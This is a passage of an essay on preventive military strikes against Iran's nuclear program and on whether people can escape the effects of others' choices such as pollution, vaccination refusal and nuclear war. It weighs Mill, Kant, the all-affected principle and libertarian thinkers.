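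Supporters of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the Iraqi program had been drifting before the raid and that Saddam Hussein then ordered a larger, secret one. Inspectors found and dismantled it only after Iraq had lost the 1991 war.

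Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. In the 12-day war that followed, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report published by Naharnet, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, and American intelligence officials told Congress in March 2025 that it was not building one.

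The best argument for the attacks is that a state with nuclear weapons can deter anyone who might take them away, so the last chance to act comes while its intentions are still uncertain. The possible benefit is also large. By the estimates of the experts Williams and colleagues surveyed, an Iranian bomb would add at least 250,000 expected deaths by 2045. If bombing reduced the chance of an Iranian bomb by ten percentage points, it would prevent about 25,000 of those deaths. Iran's government counted just over 1,000 dead in the 2025 war, but the comparison must also include deaths in the second war.

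The calculation reverses if an attack makes a bomb more likely, which can happen even if every missile hits its target. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government under inspection will try to build a bomb, and an 80% chance that it will succeed if it tries. The overall chance of a bomb is 24%. Now suppose bombing cuts the chance of success to 50% but frightens the government's leaders, doubling the chance that they will try to 60%. The overall chance rises to 30%.

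Nobody knows whether this has happened in Iran, and the attacks have made it harder to find out. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify the uranium, which they should normally check every month. They did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began. Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks. Its ambassador to the agency said that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has reason to fear that inspectors' findings could guide the next air raid, but a government that wanted to hide a weapons program would say the same. Dmitry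 Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profile* that lawmakers in Tehran have registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The attacks also have a weak basis in law. The UN Charter permits force with the Security Council's approval or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend self-defense to an attack that is about to happen, but few to one that might happen years later. If fear of a rival's future weapons were enough, India could legally have bombed Pakistan in the 1980s, and many other governments could legally bomb a neighbor today.

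Preventive force has little in common with law enforcement such as the fine that Czech officials imposed on Pavel Vavřička, although some of its defenders describe it that way. A legislature had passed the vaccination law beforehand for every family. The officials had no private quarrel with him and could fine him only once. He could appeal to judges who might have ruled against them, and he paid the fine himself. In Iran, two nuclear-armed states set the rule, judged the evidence against an enemy and carried out the sentence. Many of the people who died had no part in the nuclear program, and their families had no court to appeal to.

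Security Council sanctions are closer to a fine, although a permanent member can veto them to protect an ally. Milder measures also worked for a time. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms in return for sanctions relief, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. Critics objected that the main limits would expire within 10 to 15 years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021.

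## Whether anyone can be insulated from other people's choices

A Canadian family has no vote in India or Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons could ruin Canada's harvests, and no court in which to sue either government. Such cases suggest that no one is insulated from other people's choices, which can mean three things. It can be the factual claim that nobody can escape certain effects of those choices without an unreasonable burden. It can mean that such effects may justify restricting the choices. Or it can mean that people who cannot avoid affecting one another owe each other common rules. Each claim needs its own argument. A libertarian, for example, can agree that city residents cannot avoid smoke and still deny that a government may limit it.

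### Moving, filters, shelters and isolation

A family that moves away from a coal plant breathes cleaner air, but someone else usually moves into the house, perhaps because the smoke has made it cheap. The plant then harms about as many people as before, and the new residents are probably poorer than the family that left. Moving to a well-vaccinated town protects a baby from measles only while the new neighbors keep vaccinating, which the parents cannot control.

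People can reduce their exposure to air pollution without moving away by using an air filter. A good portable one can remove about half the fine particles from a room. Someone who spends two thirds of her time at home with the filter running would cut her exposure by about a third. If a plant upwind adds 3 micrograms per cubic meter to the air, she still breathes about 2. She also pays for the filter and the electricity.

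A fallout shelter works well for a short time. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. A cellar with two weeks of food could save a family's life. In the famine models, however, the cold lasts about a decade. Living on stored grain for that long would take about two metric tons per person. A rich family might manage to store that much, but humanity could not, because feeding everyone on Earth would take nearly six years of the world's cereal harvests.

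The most complete way to escape the effects of other people's choices is to live apart from them. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, imagines closed communities whose members never deal closely with anyone more than 1,000 miles away, and whose governments do nothing that affects outsiders. His nearest real example is Japan just before Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Isolation can keep a virus away for years, but it leaves people without immunity when the virus arrives. Measles had been absent from the Faroe Islands, in the North Atlantic, for 65 years when a traveler from Denmark brought it back in 1846. About 6,000 of the nearly 7,800 islanders fell ill within months. No barrier would keep out soot from a large nuclear war or the warming from carbon dioxide.

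The factual claim that people cannot insulate themselves from others' choices is true of everyone for those last two harms, but only of some people for measles and smoke. Most adults can get vaccinated against measles and a rich family can move away from smoke, but a three-month-old can do neither.

### Mill on people who harm themselves

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill sets out his opponents' argument that "no person is an entirely isolated being", so a man who ruins himself always hurts others too. If he wastes his money, the people who depend on him lose their support. If he ruins his health, he becomes a burden and cannot do the work he owes to others. Even if he does no direct harm to others, he sets a bad example. On this reasoning, the law could regulate almost anything a person does.

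Mill admits that such conduct can seriously affect a man's family and, to a lesser degree, society. He replies that liberty should give way only where there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", or where someone breaks a specific duty. A spendthrift who cannot pay his debts deserves blame for failing his creditors, and would deserve just as much if he had invested their money prudently. The law should not punish a man simply for being drunk, but it should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. Mill calls the remaining effects "contingent" or "constructive" injury, and thinks society can bear them for the sake of freedom.

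Refusing a measles vaccine creates a definite risk to others. An adult who refuses a tetanus vaccine might end up in hospital at other people's expense, but Mill would have society bear that kind of indirect cost. Smoke is a harder case, because Mill protects conduct that does no "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual", and nobody can name the people whom smoke kills. But he does not protect conduct that creates a definite risk to the public, and 77 extra deaths a year in a city are definite enough if the evidence establishes their cause and rough number. The odds of harm from nuclear weapons are disputed, but a risk can be definite even when its odds are unknown. Otherwise a man who fired a revolver at a sleeping friend without checking how many chambers were loaded would have a better defense than one who had checked.

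An effect can be serious and inescapable without justifying any restriction. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard (1982) describes Jim, who is about to become engaged to Susan when Bob wins her away. Jim cannot avoid the loss, and it may hurt him more than a case of measles would, but nobody thinks the law should have stopped Bob. Mill reaches the same result by protecting only those interests that ought to count as rights. He also gives little weight to offense. A neighbor who is merely appalled that a family has refused a vaccine has a much weaker complaint than the parents of an infant whom the refusal endangers.

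Whether people can avoid an effect still matters, because Mill leaves adults free to do what "needs not affect" others "unless they like". The case for a restriction is weaker if people can avoid the effect easily and effectively. If they can't, the person who creates the risk can't use that defense, but the harm must still justify the restriction.

### Kant on people who cannot avoid one another

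In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), also translated as the *Science of Right*, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side must accept common laws. He starts from a single right that everyone has from birth, the right to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that by freedom he means independence from being constrained by another person's choice, as far as that is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else.

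The earth's surface is limited, so people cannot spread out far enough to avoid affecting one another. Sooner or later they will disagree about what belongs to whom. Without a public authority, each does "what seems good and right in his own eyes", and no judge can settle the dispute. Whoever prevails makes the other live by the winner's private judgment, which the right to freedom rules out. Kant concludes that people in "unavoidable coexistence" must submit to public law, and that they may force one another to do so. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, describe this as a duty people owe to each other.

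Ripstein (2009) points out in *Force and Freedom* that Kant's argument does not depend on people being biased or ignorant, whereas Hobbes and Locke blamed such conflicts on human failings. Suppose two honest neighbors agree about the effects of smoke from a wood stove. One thinks it acceptable to add one in a million to someone's yearly risk of death, and the other would allow only one in ten million. Whether the first lights his stove or the second puts it out, one of them has to live by the other's standard. A rule that binds both, made by an authority that answers to both, avoids this.

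The argument also helps with the paralysis problem, in which any threshold for acceptable risk looks arbitrary. People who must share the air need some limit, and a legislature has a better claim to choose it than either neighbor does, even though a limit of one in a million is just as arbitrary when a legislature adopts it.

Kant's argument shows that people need a common rule, but not how strict it should be. Utah's lenient vaccination law and New York's strict one both meet that requirement, because both are public law. Kant also applied the argument to nations, writing that they can never be safe from one another's violence without law. But Capps and Rivers read him as favoring a loose confederation of republics over a world government. Such a confederation would still leave the Canadian family without a judge who could restrain India or Pakistan.

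Kant also denied the vote to women and to anyone who depended on someone else for a living, although the law would bind them too.

### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, says it appeals to people because they want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he saw that it might extend the vote beyond a country's own citizens. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in US elections.

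According to Fung and Gray, Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In his 2024 essay, he explains that people have usually voted with their neighbors instead because living close together used to be a good sign that they would affect one another often, deeply and in many ways. It is a less reliable sign now, so he proposes a higher level of elected government for matters that cross borders. Local governments would still handle local matters, and some parts of life would remain outside any government's control.

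A rival principle would give a say only to the people a law binds. That would have left out the residents of Warren County, who breathed smoke from a plant that Pennsylvania regulated. The all-affected principle includes them, so it fits spillover harm better.

Having a vote does not guarantee protection. In the earlier example, a hamlet of 100 people would breathe a power plant's smoke so that 100,000 customers could save a little on electricity. Because the price affects the customers, they would vote too, and the hamlet would lose by a thousand to one. Some theorists would weight votes by how much each person has at stake. The hamlet would still lose by two to one, because the customers' total savings are twice the value placed on the residents' risk. Only Goodin's limits on what a majority may decide could protect the hamlet, and those limits need a separate defense. Infants could not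 vote under either system.

The full proposal has little chance of being adopted for nuclear weapons. Most people live in countries without them and could outvote the nuclear-armed states, which would never agree to that. Fung and Gray describe a weaker version in which decision-makers must at least review how their choices affect other people. International law already requires something similar of a government that licenses a coal plant near its border. A nuclear-armed state could publish an estimate of how its war plans would affect harvests in other countries without giving up any warheads.

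### Libertarian replies

Rothbard thought the law should forbid only physical invasions of a person's body or property. He counted smoke that people can see or smell as an invasion even if it does no damage, unless the polluter had earned a right to emit it by being there first. Gases and particles too small to notice count only if the victim proves harm, and proves beyond a reasonable doubt that this polluter caused it. Rothbard knew of the complaint that victims of air pollution could almost never prove this. If so, he wrote, "we must assent uncomplainingly", because he thought it worse for a court to coerce an innocent firm than to let a guilty one go. He rejected every pollution statute because these laws restrict firms that no court has found guilty of harming anyone.

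Rothbard's standard would make harmless barbecue smoke illegal as soon as it crossed a fence, unless the cook had been there first, but would allow invisible particles that killed 77 people a year in a city. An essay on the economics website Econlib argues that Rothbard's demands for proof undo, in practice, the absolute right against pollution that he claimed to defend. People can believe in property rights without making such demands. American Scientist's *How Property Rights Can Fight Pollution* (2020) also starts from property rights, but calls toxic contamination a form of trespass even when it is invisible.

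Rothbard is right that a court should not find a firm guilty of killing a particular person on statistical evidence alone. But regulators can justify an emissions limit or a tax by the firm's share of a risk to the whole population, for which the evidence is much stronger. Rothbard comes close to conceding this in his own solution for car exhaust. He suggested making roads private and letting people who live nearby sue the owners, who would then set emission rules for the cars they admitted. Drivers would still have to obey an emissions rule, but a company would write it instead of a legislature.

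He also argued that the law can only move risk from one person to another, not reduce it overall. About noise, he concluded that whoever wants a soundproof room must pay for it. Like Coase's point that harm is reciprocal, this is reasonable for someone unusually sensitive to ordinary sounds, but it does not hold for risk in general. When the Portland plant stopped burning coal, low birth weight became less common downwind, and this did not require babies elsewhere to be born smaller.

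The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1982), in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, was more interested in why people complain about pollution. He thought culture largely determines which dangers people notice. Those who worry about foreign attack, for example, tend to worry less about pollution at home. In his view, small egalitarian groups used sweeping claims about pollution to condemn markets and large organizations, because a threat to life seems to demand radical change. He endorsed Rothbard's standard of proof, but accepted that physical pollution could be a real problem and suggested a fixed public budget for relieving the worst uncompensated damage. Manuel Klausner, a lawyer commenting on the paper, objected that Rothbard had not shown why pollution cases need such a strict standard.

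Wildavsky's theory may explain why some dangers get more attention than others, but it cannot show which of them are real. His list of alarms included warnings that the world was running out of oxygen and that it was exceeding its carbon budget. The first was wrong, and the second has held up well. People could distinguish the two only by taking measurements, regardless of what those who raised the alarms thought of capitalism.

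Robert Levy, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes more, calling government mandates for COVID-19 vaccination "a close call" at a time when nearly 170 million Americans were fully vaccinated. He argued that punishing someone who has already hurt another person is routine, but that rights theory is "difficult to apply" to people who merely endanger others. The theory does not establish how much extra risk a person must put up with before he may demand protection. Levy therefore weighed costs and benefits, beginning with the vaccine's safety and the harm that might occur without a mandate.

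This is an important admission from someone who starts with individual rights, because it leaves the amount of acceptable risk to a public decision. He also counts harm to patients who could not get care because COVID-19 cases had filled the hospitals, which fits badly with a theory of rights. Injured skiers fill hospital beds too, and Mill would probably treat both as contingent injury unless the shortage became so severe that each new patient clearly endangered others.

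### Exposure to the people who make the rules

A rule that protects people from their neighbors' choices exposes them to the choices of legislators and officials. Mill's strongest argument against public interference in private conduct is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He trusted majorities more on questions of duty to others, because people are then judging their own interests. His reasoning is less reassuring for vaccination, because voters are also judging what risk someone else's child should take.

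Official mistakes can do great harm because one decision reaches so many people. In 1976 the US government, fearing a deadly swine flu epidemic, vaccinated about 45 million people in under three months. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Vaccination was voluntary. If the government had made it compulsory for the whole population, the same mistake would have caused about 2,200 cases. *Buck v. Bell* shows that officials can also do terrible harm on purpose, with the Supreme Court's approval.

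Kant defends public law too confidently on this point. He thought that when the state stops one person from interfering with another's freedom, it only removes an obstacle to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the first person loses as much freedom as the second gains. This is plausible when the police free a hostage, but not in the case of the West Virginia girl who lost her place at an online school, since her exclusion protected almost nobody. Capps and Rivers note that Kant also denied that people may resist their sovereign, so in his view someone harmed by a bad law can only argue for changing it.

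People can at least see a law, challenge it in court and vote against those who passed it, but they have nobody to appeal to when smoke comes from a thousand chimneys. These safeguards are worth less when the damage is permanent, as with some vaccine injuries. They also need to cover decisions to remove a rule, because people downwind are as exposed to the EPA's judgment when it repeals an emissions limit as a power company is when the agency imposes one.

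People can also escape a rule, but doing so can be as hard as escaping smoke. A New York parent who objects to the school vaccination law can teach the child at home or move to a state with wider exemptions. But if staying in Warren County did not show that a mother accepted the smoke, staying in New York does not show that a parent accepts the law. Under the all-affected principle, both that parent and the parents of the infant next door have a claim to be heard when legislators write the law.
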